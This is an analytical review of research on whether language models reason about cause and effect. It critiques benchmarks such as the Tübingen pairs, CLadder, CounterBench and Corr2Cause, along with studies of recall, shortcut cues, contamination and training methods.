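A language model can answer many causal questions without working anything out, because people have already written the answers down. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer, and many textbooks, web pages and news articles now repeat it. Training on this text makes "cancer" a likely continuation of "smoking causes lung", and "yes" a likely answer when a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. Sentences like "smoking causes cancer" are also much more common than sentences like "cancer causes smoking", so a model can learn the direction of causation from the wording and answer the reversed question correctly.

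Amit Sharma, a researcher at Microsoft, once asked a GPT model both questions and was surprised when it answered them correctly. In an episode of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, he recalls believing that causality required data from interventions and that language models had only observations.

Recall is a kind of pattern matching, but it can still work when a question is reworded. A popular fact appears in the training text in many wordings, so a model may well recognise it in a new one. Recall is likely to fail when nobody has written the answer down, or when a question describes an unusual situation in which the familiar fact does not hold.

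### Naming the cause in a pair

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan tested whether language models could tell which of two variables causes the other, using the 108 pairs in the Tübingen collection, such as altitude and temperature. The models reached high accuracy from the variables' names alone, without the measurements that statistical methods use to infer the direction. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) describes how the same researchers tested GPT models on 100 true or false causal relations from a data set on neuropathic pain.

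These results can't show that the models inferred anything, because a pair of names contains nothing to infer from. A person who says that altitude affects temperature is usually remembering it too. Recalled knowledge can still be useful because statistical methods lack it. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* reports that combining models' causal knowledge with data improved the recovery of causal graphs in eight fields, though the graphs had only 5 to 48 variables.

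Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) also question the Tübingen pairs in *Causal Parrots*. The collection's compilers do not guarantee that every listed answer is correct. One pair consists of the week when a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein content. A correct answer there reveals little about a model's grasp of dairy farming, since protein content obviously cannot affect the date.

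A later test gave weaker results, although the models were small. *ACCESS* (2025) combines 1,494 causal relations between abstract events with 1,000 random pairs, and gives the models no context. GPT-4o mini did best of the four models, with modest accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often reported causal links between events that had none. They suggest that this bias may come from the training text. Writers use phrases such as "therefore" and "lead to" when one event causes another, but they seldom write that two events are unrelated, so a model trained on such text would have seen few examples of unrelated events described as such. Not every model has this bias. Alibaba's Qwen models often reply that there is too little information even when the context contains the answer.

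### What observation cannot settle

Sharma's expectation was supported by the causal hierarchy theorem, which formalises Pearl's claim about the three levels of causal questions. As Zečević and colleagues summarise the theorem, observational data cannot uniquely determine causal statements without causal assumptions.

The hand-operated sprinkler from the first section, which ran mostly on dry nights, shows why. Suppose the records cover the sprinkler and the grass but not the rain. Now imagine a second lawn, under a glass roof, whose owner tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to run the sprinkler. There the grass is wet on 83% of mornings after the sprinkler ran and on 75% of other mornings, and the sprinkler alone causes the difference.

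| Chance of wet grass | Lawn in the rain | Lawn under glass |
|---|---|---|
| After nights when the sprinkler happened to run | 83% | 83% |
| After nights when it happened to stay off | 75% | 75% |
| If someone forced it on every night | 89% | 83% |
| If someone forced it off every night | 46% | 75% |

Both sprinklers run on half of all nights, so the two sets of records look the same, and recording more nights would not show which lawn they came from. An added assumption can make it possible to tell, even if the assumption is not about the graph. For example, Zečević and colleagues mention a method that recovers the causal direction between altitude and temperature from measurements by assuming that the relation is linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve.

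*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives a higher-stakes example, in which a quarter of the patients with a disease are naturally resistant to it. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients who have it. The drug saves everyone who is resistant and kills everyone who is not. If every patient had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Yet the drug looks excellent, because 74% of the patients who happen to take it survive, compared with 32% of the rest.

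Suppose someone runs a trial and publishes those last two figures. A language model can learn the sentence that reports them as it learns any other. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what observing patients can reveal about the effects of treating them. The model has instead observed text, which contains the result of an intervention.

However, the theorem applies to the text, which is an observational record of what people chose to publish. If journals are more likely to publish trials in which a drug worked, a model trained on those journals will overestimate how well drugs work, and adding more articles selected in the same way will not correct the error.

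Pearl argued in 2018 that learning systems operate at the level of association. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether programs were still limited to that level, Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that he had needed to reconsider his proof. He had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information.

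But Pearl didn't conclude that the models reason causally. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one of them had held his fire. Its first replies contained digressions, such as a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After several more prompts, it answered that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner, and Pearl graded this answer A+. He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model, and that a problem about inoculations with the same structure would need the same prompting from scratch. His revised view therefore depends on how well models generalise, which no theorem about observational data can settle.

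### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues use this gap in the theorem to argue that language models merely recite causal statements. They start from the structural causal model, a set of equations that each determine one variable from its direct causes and outside noise. The variables are usually quantities such as rainfall or income, but a variable can also be a fact about another causal model. They use this possibility to define a meta structural causal model. A model M2 is meta with respect to M1 if the observational distribution of M2 is enough to answer questions about interventions in M1.

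Their example is a real correlation: countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because national wealth explains both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. The other countries have neither. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. Making a randomly chosen country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

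The meta model has one variable, W, whose value is the graph Chocolate ← Wealth → Laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and can conclude that

P(laureates | do(chocolate)) = P(laureates) = 1/4.

An encyclopedia article can serve as W, because reading it is an observation and what the reader observes is a causal fact. The example does not fit the definition exactly, since W provides only the graph and the figure of one quarter has to come from ordinary data about countries. It still shows that a learner who only observes can answer an interventional question correctly if causal facts are among the things observed.

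The conjecture goes much further, holding that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises its training error. To prove this, according to Zečević and colleagues, someone would have to identify the meta model that generated the causal facts in the training text, show that those facts are the best answers by the training objective, and show that language models do give them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult", so their experiments address only the last. The paper's claim that language models "cannot be causal" is therefore much stronger than what it proves.

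One weakness of the conjecture is that it leaves unclear what counts as a fact in the training data. Six of the paper's questions describe short causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and ask whether one causes another. GPT-3 got none of the six right and GPT-4 got them all. GPT-4 could not have learned what causes a Wahrg from a web page, so it must have applied something more general, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. If such a rule counts as a recalled fact, the conjecture rules out very little; otherwise, GPT-4's answers are evidence against it. Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have been trained on some of their other questions, about physics and chains of letters, because an earlier version of the paper was already online.

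The reference to training error doesn't rule out causal computation either, because training can reward a model for computing an answer as well as for memorising it (see the first section).

In another experiment, the models had to recall the arrows of six small graphs by answering questions about one pair of variables at a time, in five different wordings. GPT-4's version of a five-variable graph about cancer differed from the accepted one by an average of 7.4 arrows, slightly worse than GPT-3's. GPT-3's answers also changed noticeably with the wording. Zečević and colleagues conclude that the models are weak parrots even at reciting. But poor recall explains only the wrong answers, and is no reason to think that the right ones came from recall.

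### Learning from written records of experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that some of the text a model reads contains interventional data. The results of an experiment are still interventional when we read about them in a paper. Scientific articles and descriptions of how someone fixed a computer program record what people changed, what happened next and often why. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a learner could pick up a method of investigation from such records and use it on a new system to collect the interventional data that the theorem requires.

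They tested this with a small neural network that learned only by imitating recorded actions. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. In the recordings, an expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. The training recordings included no graph in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, the network intervened for itself on graphs where the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it, and then had to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations.

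The network cannot have recalled that D affects E, because its training did not include that relation. It had learned a procedure and applied it to new results. However, it had to intervene during the test, as follow-up experiments showed that observing the new system was not enough.

The researchers also gave a text version of a related game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In each game, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could then solve games that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked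 best on the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

This is evidence that passive training can teach more than a set of causal facts. The systems were simple, though, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

### Questions from new articles

If models depend on recalled facts, they should do worse on events after their training data ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. The training data of the four models they studied ended between September 2021 and August 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into 3,461 easy and 3,461 hard multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. For the hard set, it also made up false cause-effect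 pairs as wrong options.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers under direct prompting. COPA and e-CARE are older question sets, built from text published before 2011 and 2020, respectively.

| Questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| New articles, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
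| New articles, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that these models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training and can't derive new knowledge by reasoning. The scores fit that view but don't establish it. Scores differ at least as much between the two older sets as between e-CARE and the easy new questions (by 13 and 10 points, respectively, for Claude 3 Opus), so something other than the age of the text must have a large effect on difficulty. A better comparison would use questions made the same way as the new ones, but from articles the models could have seen in training. Chi and colleagues did not make such a set.

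The background passages often supply the facts needed for an answer, so the questions partly test reading comprehension, and the models' ignorance of recent events can't fully explain their low scores.

The researchers checked whether bad questions explained the results. They gave each of 260 hard questions to three volunteers, selected for doing well on similar ones, and kept the 232 that at least two answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on these, only slightly better than before. The researchers also checked whether the models had already seen the text, but this check is less convincing. It assumes that unseen text contains more words to which a model assigns low probability, and the reported figures show the opposite for the new questions. The publication dates are better evidence that the questions were new.

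Changing the prompt helped little. Step-by-step reasoning raised or lowered scores on the hard questions by less than one point. The researchers' own method, which retrieves relevant general knowledge and reminds the model of its goal, added 0.4 to 2.2 points. In a version where several options could be correct, the models missed true causes more often than they chose false ones. The 2023 evaluation found the opposite bias, towards "yes", so language models do not have a general tendency to see causes where there are none.

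Chi and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that models fail because predicting each word from the ones before it encourages them to confuse the order of a text with the order of causes. In "the school closed because it rained", for example, the effect comes first. The argument isn't conclusive, because a model answering a question has the whole sentence to work with, including the word "because". One way to test it is to tell a model the same story forwards and backwards and compare its answers.

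### Stories told backwards or against expectation

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment at Carnegie Mellon University and reported it in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. They used stories rather than formal problems that require calculating probabilities, because a wrong answer to such a problem may only reflect poor arithmetic. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and the main results are for GPT-4o.

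A model invented a chain of causally linked events, then wrote a story that stated every link. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The forward version of the story mentions the events in that order. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, says the successful wine tasting made it possible, and then explains that the exhibition led to the tasting. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains recovered the correct order from more than 98% of a sample of 150 stories, so the stories were clear enough for people.

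GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well. On the reverse stories, it often mistook the first event mentioned for the cause, and it did worse as the chains grew from 4 events towards 20. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples helped much.

Asking for the whole causal graph instead of an answer about two events did help. A simple program followed the arrows in that graph to see whether one event led to the other. This method was about 50% more accurate on the reverse stories than asking directly, and it worked as well on them as on the forward ones. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o its own graph together with the story and asked again, the improvement disappeared.

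The second experiment tested the model on stories that contradicted what it had learned in training. In one story, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. The job therefore leads to her happiness in the story, although stressful jobs usually make people less happy. The researchers repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a large database of causal claims from the web. They asked the model to identify atypical relations, and it labeled about 5% of them that way. They then compared stories that contained these relations with stories that did not. The model wrote some of the stories, and others joined sentences from the original web pages.

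| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's wording, agrees with prior knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model's wording, conflicts with prior knowledge | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, agrees with prior knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflicts with prior knowledge | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Some of these errors may be reasonable caution. One CauseNet chain runs from the erosion of stream banks to higher prices. Each link can be true in its own setting even if the first event never affected the last, especially when the sentences come from unrelated web pages, so a model that doubts the overall connection is not clearly wrong. Caution doesn't justify the error in the stressful job example, where a single story about one person spells out every step.

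The extracted graphs show that the models had not misread the stories. To score 98.7%, a model must identify nearly all the links correctly, including those that are unlikely given its prior knowledge. Part of the improvement could come from the program, which follows the chains without error. But GPT-4o followed chains of the same length well when the order of events and its prior knowledge both pointed to the right answer. The failures therefore come mostly from familiar expectations overriding information that the model could extract when asked.

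This is a narrower problem than the parrots argument describes, because a system that could only recite training facts could not have written down the unusual links. It still matters in practice because people often consult a model about unusual cases. Forks, where one event has several effects, and colliders also lowered accuracy, but by much less. Extracting the graph did not clearly help with either.

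## Formal causal problems: calculation or surface cues

GPT-4o's mistakes with unusual stories came mostly from expectations it had learned about the world. Formal causal problems leave less room for such expectations because each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers needed to calculate the answer. The best-known source of these problems is CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no causal questions and calculates the correct answers. The best models now get about 94% of its questions right. They could be calculating the answers or relying on patterns in the questions that have nothing to do with causation.

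### How CLadder builds a question

The program combines a causal graph, a set of probabilities, a story that names the variables, and one of ten types of question. Templates turn these into sentences, and a formula gives the answer. A question in this style about the hand-operated sprinkler would have four parts:

- an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned factors;
- the graph, in which rain affects the sprinkler and the grass, and the sprinkler affects the grass;
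- the numbers: it rains on 50% of nights; on dry nights, the chance of wet grass is 10% with the sprinkler off and 82% with it on; on rainy nights, it is 82% and 96.4%;
- the question: will running the sprinkler increase the chance of wet grass?

To answer it, we average over the weather with the formula from the first section:

P(wet | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.892

P(wet | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.46

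Statisticians call the difference, 0.432, the average treatment effect. It is positive, so the answer is yes. If the template had used "decrease" instead of "increase", the answer would be no.

Another type, the deterministic counterfactual, uses rules instead of probabilities. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reprints one in which a room goes dark if someone blows out the candle and the candle has wax. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle. The rule requires both conditions, so the answer is no. A version that defies common sense replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother, and the answer stays the same.

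In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to write 9,866 new questions and gave them to older and newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of OpenAI's models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0 | – |
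| GPT-4o | 70.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

### Cues that give away the answer

Clarke and colleagues found that many of the answers follow from simple features of the text. For questions about the average treatment effect, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough. In the sprinkler question, these probabilities are 10% and 82%, so the answer is yes, and the information about rain is unnecessary. Some of these questions contain seven probabilities, but the first two are still enough. The same method works for questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the difference a cause made in the cases where it was present.

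The program's code contains other giveaways. In questions about collider bias, the correct answer depends only on whether the template asks if one variable affects another (always no) or does *not* affect it (always yes). Many stories keep the direction of their effects fixed, so recognising the story can be enough to answer the question. In the graph X → V ← Y, intervening on X never changes Y, whatever the probabilities, but this isn't really a flaw in the test because a good causal reasoner would use that fact too.

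To see how many questions such cues could answer, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, a few of the probabilities and their products, and whether the question contained words such as "increase" and "not". It had no representation of a causal graph, but it answered 87% of the questions correctly, more than any of the language models did without reasoning first.

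Language models can learn the cues as well. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on CLadder's questions and answers, which the models had probably not seen before. Accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and for all four models it exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The models improved at about the same rate even though they ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign of superficial learning.

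This matters because test material can end up in a model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. New questions prevent a model from reciting memorised answers, but a model that has seen enough old ones may have learned the generator's patterns. CLadder's data has been public since 2023, and there are many copies online. In one study that Clarke and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. Clarke and colleagues conclude that today's high scores most likely come from such exposure. As with the collider tests, nobody outside the AI companies can check whether this is true.

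### Removing information from the questions

The researchers also deleted text that a causal calculation should need. When they removed the background conditions, the causal graph or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

However, a small loss is partly what we would expect from a good reasoner, because some questions can be answered without the graph. Questions about overall probabilities and correlations depend only on the numbers, and the candle question states its rule in a separate sentence that already implies the arrows. These three types make up 3,360 of the 9,866 questions. Even the sprinkler question doesn't need its graph, since the sprinkler makes wet grass more likely on both dry and rainy nights, and no mixture of the two can reverse that. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew random questions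 about interventions and counterfactuals from their own question generator. For 57.9% of them, a simpler calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy would give the same answer.

Next, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second probability, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that accuracy should have dropped to 50%, because nobody can calculate the answers from what remains.

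But an educated guess can beat 50%. Suppose the answer depends on which of two probabilities is larger, each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we can see only one. If we guess that the visible one is larger when it exceeds 0.5 and smaller otherwise, we will be right 75% of the time. When all the numbers are missing, everyday knowledge about the story probably still helps, and in the graph X → V ← Y the numbers were never necessary. Scores above chance therefore show that the models used something other than the full calculation, but not that they had learned CLadder's quirks.

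A third experiment gives better evidence of brittleness. The researchers deleted one token at a time from questions about overall probabilities and ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each version. On one question the model was always right until they removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. None of these changes affected the calculation, so this is brittle pattern matching as defined in the first section.

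It is less clear whether any of this applies to models that reason before answering. The discussion of the deleted graphs and probabilities does not name the five models or give their reasoning settings. The single-word experiment was probably done without reasoning. Its results are labeled "gpt-5.2", which is the accuracy table's label for that setting. GPT-5.2 with reasoning also got 99.1% of this type of question right, so 8% accuracy on one of them would be very unusual.

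### Where the cue explanation fails

Clarke and colleagues also published accuracy by question type, and these figures don't fit their conclusion well. If GPT-5.5 relied on the same cues as the random forest, the two should do well and badly on roughly the same types.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
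| Overall probability | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Backdoor adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

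The biggest discrepancy is in deterministic counterfactuals. The random forest does no better than a coin toss on them, so its cues can't explain why GPT-5.5 gets 94.0% right when it reasons first. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 follows a short chain of rules, although it could have found subtler cues that the forest's inputs don't capture.

The collider bias results also suggest that GPT-5.2 with reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol had not learned CLadder's regularities. A model that had learned them should find these questions the easiest, because the wording alone determines the answer. Yet the two models scored 58.6% and 69.7% on them, and above 86% on every other type. The phrasing may explain the low scores. The forest's list of telltale phrases includes "does it mean", which suggests that these questions state a correlation and ask whether it means that X affects Y, or that X does not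 affect Y. Correlation establishes neither, so "no" is a defensible answer to both versions, and always saying "no" would score 50%. On this reading, the two models answered the questions as worded and had not learned the answer key. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%, which could be a sign that it had learned the key.

With reasoning, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also score nearly the same on the effect of treatment on the treated, between 88.3% and 88.6%, while the forest scores 99.0%. Dai and colleagues report that some CLadder questions are ambiguous or omit necessary information. If the models disagree with the answer key on the same questions, those questions may be flawed, and only a system trained on the key would match it.

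Cues alone also make it hard to explain why letting the same network reason first raised its score by 9 to 15 points. Comparing two numbers and checking for the word "decrease" takes no written work, so a model that had absorbed these tricks should do well without it. We would expect this gain if the models were doing arithmetic and following rules, though reasoning could also help a model recall or apply a more complicated trick, such as comparing products of probabilities.

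GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on each of the original public sets, including one with nonsense names, one that contradicts common sense, and one that reverses the usual direction of the effects. A model that only recognised each story and recalled its usual answer would not score so evenly, but GPT-5.5 may have seen all of these sets in training.

The criticism of CLadder still stands. A score in the eighties is no evidence of causal reasoning when a random forest can match it, and the answers models give without reasoning are fragile. When models do reason before answering, the better explanation is that they calculate from the numbers and rules in the question. This doesn't show how much they use the causal graph, because so many of the questions can be answered without it.

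### The near-chance scores on CounterBench

The strongest evidence for Clarke and colleagues comes from CounterBench, a different test with 1,200 counterfactual questions, each involving 5 to 9 invented events. Half the answers are "yes" and half are "no". In one question, an event called Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk does not, and it causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which in turn causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens and leads to Wrox through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd.

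Chen, Singh and colleagues tested models from 2022 to 2024 with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained only the question. CausalCoT, a method from the original CLadder paper, added instructions to write down the graph, the type of question and a formula before calculating. CoIn, their own method, added worked examples and instructions to go through the rules one by one and then check the result. In 2026, Clarke and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and asked for a one-word answer.

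| Model or person | Prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain, 2025 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | CausalCoT, 2025 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | CoIn, 2025 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o | One word, 2026 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | One word, 2026 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | One word, 2026 | 52.1 |
| Two PhD students | 200 questions, after practice | 97.75 |

GPT-5.6 Sol can probably do the problems that GPT-4o could do with a better prompt, especially as GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93.4% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. The labels in the 2026 run can't have been scrambled, because other systems scored well above 50% in it. None of the following explanations has been tested.

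The one-word format probably explains the low scores of models that didn't reason first. In a study a year earlier, GPT-4o scored about the same with the plain prompt, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees a score of 50%. The format is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could reason before giving their one word, though the request for such a short answer may have led them to reason very little.

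Unstated conventions could lower the score of even a model that does reason. In the Nuv question, the step from "no Nuv" to "no Druk" assumes a closed world, in which nothing else causes Druk. The full example questions include an instruction to imagine a world without unmentioned factors, but the shortened versions that Chen, Singh and colleagues use to illustrate the question types omit it. If the 2026 prompts also omitted it, a careful model could conclude that nothing follows from Nuv's absence, answer "no" every time and score 50%. The two PhD students had practice questions and written guidelines, and they discussed the conventions before they started. CoIn's worked examples give models similar help.

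Some of the conventions don't make sense, though. In the worked example CoIn shows models, pexu causes kraz, and hwax occurs only if pexu occurs and kraz does not. Hwax can therefore never occur, yet in the question someone observes it. Dai and colleagues also classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous.

Other results from the 2026 test complicate the claim that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. Open models trained on 4,000 CLadder questions scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, up from about 50% before training. They could have learned useful rules, the closed-world convention or cues that both tests share. The random forest scored 79.1%, which is very odd because it was at chance on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues do not explain this. Publishing how often each model answered "no", and repeating the test with the conventions stated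 explicitly, would show whether the reasoning models really fail.

### Training models on causal problems

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to teach models causal reasoning directly. It introduces Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions that list the correlations among two to six variables and ask whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A correlates with B, C correlates with B, A and C are independent, and there are no other variables. Then A must cause B, because a chain through B or a shared cause at B would make A and C correlate, which leaves only the collider A → B ← C.

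None of the 17 models the researchers tested in 2023 did well. GPT-4's F1 score was 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of valid claims that a model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are valid. After fine-tuning, the best model, a version of RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 95. But it had mostly learned the wording. Its score fell to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the claims, and to 68 when they replaced the letters A, B, C with Z, Y, X.

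The method of training seems to matter. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared several methods on a model with 14 billion parameters. These included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own and is rewarded when the final answer is right and in the required format. Both used 3,500 problems, and the model had to give a probability to four decimal places, so it could not score by guessing yes or no.

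| Test (% correct) | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problems (CaLM) | 70.2 | 93.5 |
| Reworded problems | 62.2 | 85.7 |
| Name of the required quantity removed | 39.5 | 89.6 |
| Confounded problems only | 53.9 | 86.5 |
| Two useless facts added | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 54.4 | 86.5 |

The reinforcement learning figures in the second and third rows are averages of two methods, and the others are for the better one. In the last test, the model could reply that information was missing, an option that CLadder's yes-or-no questions lack. The results suggest that a model trained to imitate examples depends on their wording, while one trained with feedback on its answers learns something more robust. Most of these tests were designed to check whether the gains came from shortcuts, so Clarke and colleagues' objection that the study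 did not investigate this is unfair.

However, all of the tests are modified versions of the same kind of problem, and the answer key can contradict the wording of a question. In the study's main example, a variable called "appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low, and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the key's answer is "yes", with a value of 0.3847, because its formula subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order. A model that answered the question as worded would be marked wrong.

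If this example is typical, it could explain why OpenAI's o3 got 84% of the questions about average treatment effects right but only 30% of the questions of this type, and why Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76% and 32%. The trained model scored 90% on this type. Some of that improvement may come from learning the order in which the answer key subtracts, but nobody has checked.

A model that has learned to reason should also improve on problems from other sources. Dai and colleagues say that models trained on data like this tend to overfit to the benchmarks it came from. They wrote 66,603 training examples of 18 types, each expressed in symbols, program code or an everyday story, and limited the share of questions that simpler calculations could solve. On seven benchmarks outside the training data, their models beat those trained on two earlier data sets by an average of 8.1%. But on new questions of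 the 18 types, their best model got only 53% right, up from 25% before training. Natural language stories, code and unfamiliar question types are evidently harder to learn than problems generated from one set of templates.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) made guessing even harder. They had a language model write causal systems as short computer programs, adding one variable at a time, and ran the programs to get the correct answers. The tested model had to predict every variable's value after an intervention or in a counterfactual, so guessing just one correctly earned no credit. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programs with meaningless four-letter variable names, using only those of its own solutions that gave the right answer.

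The model's accuracy on new programs of the same kind rose from 15% to 39%, and on programs about medicine, which the training didn't cover, it rose from 18% to 31%. It also improved on medical problems written in ordinary language and on causal problems built by other researchers. This is better evidence of transferable skill than a high score on familiar templates, because the names, the subject and the form of the problem all changed. The skill is still limited, and Astorga and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that the model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

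GPT-5.5 scored 45% on the meaningless programs and 61% on the medical ones, far below its 94.7% on CLadder. It could reason the same way on both tests and still show this difference, because errors on individual values add up. A model that gets each of ten values right 92% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 43% of the time.

### Longer problems and real data

Errors that build up over many steps would also explain why most models get worse on compositional problems, in which the answer to one causal question depends on the answers to others. Maasch and colleagues tested such problems in 2025, and according to Clarke and colleagues, only OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did not get worse as the problems became more complex. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also ranked o1 first in a test that altered arithmetic word problems. The test, which used only 50 examples, compared how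 often a change to the problem should switch a yes-or-no outcome with how often it did so in the model's answers. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but both results fit the pattern on CLadder, where reasoning before answering makes the largest difference.

A formal problem also states the graph and the relevant probabilities, whereas a researcher with a spreadsheet has to decide what to calculate. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on that decision with simulated data sets of more than 500 cases each, built around 15 common statistical traps. In one of them, Simpson's paradox, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects who takes the drug and who recovers.

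The best model, o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the available marks when it answered from the raw data and 43.0% when it could write code to analyse the data. It did much better with hints. Without code, it scored 60.7% on the easiest questions, which named the variable to adjust for. The hardest only asked whether the treatment affected the outcome, and its score fell to 17.8%, or 32.8% with code. So the model could often make an adjustment when told to, but did not make it unprompted. The marking scheme may exaggerate this failure, since a short answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose marks for leaving out parts of the analysis.

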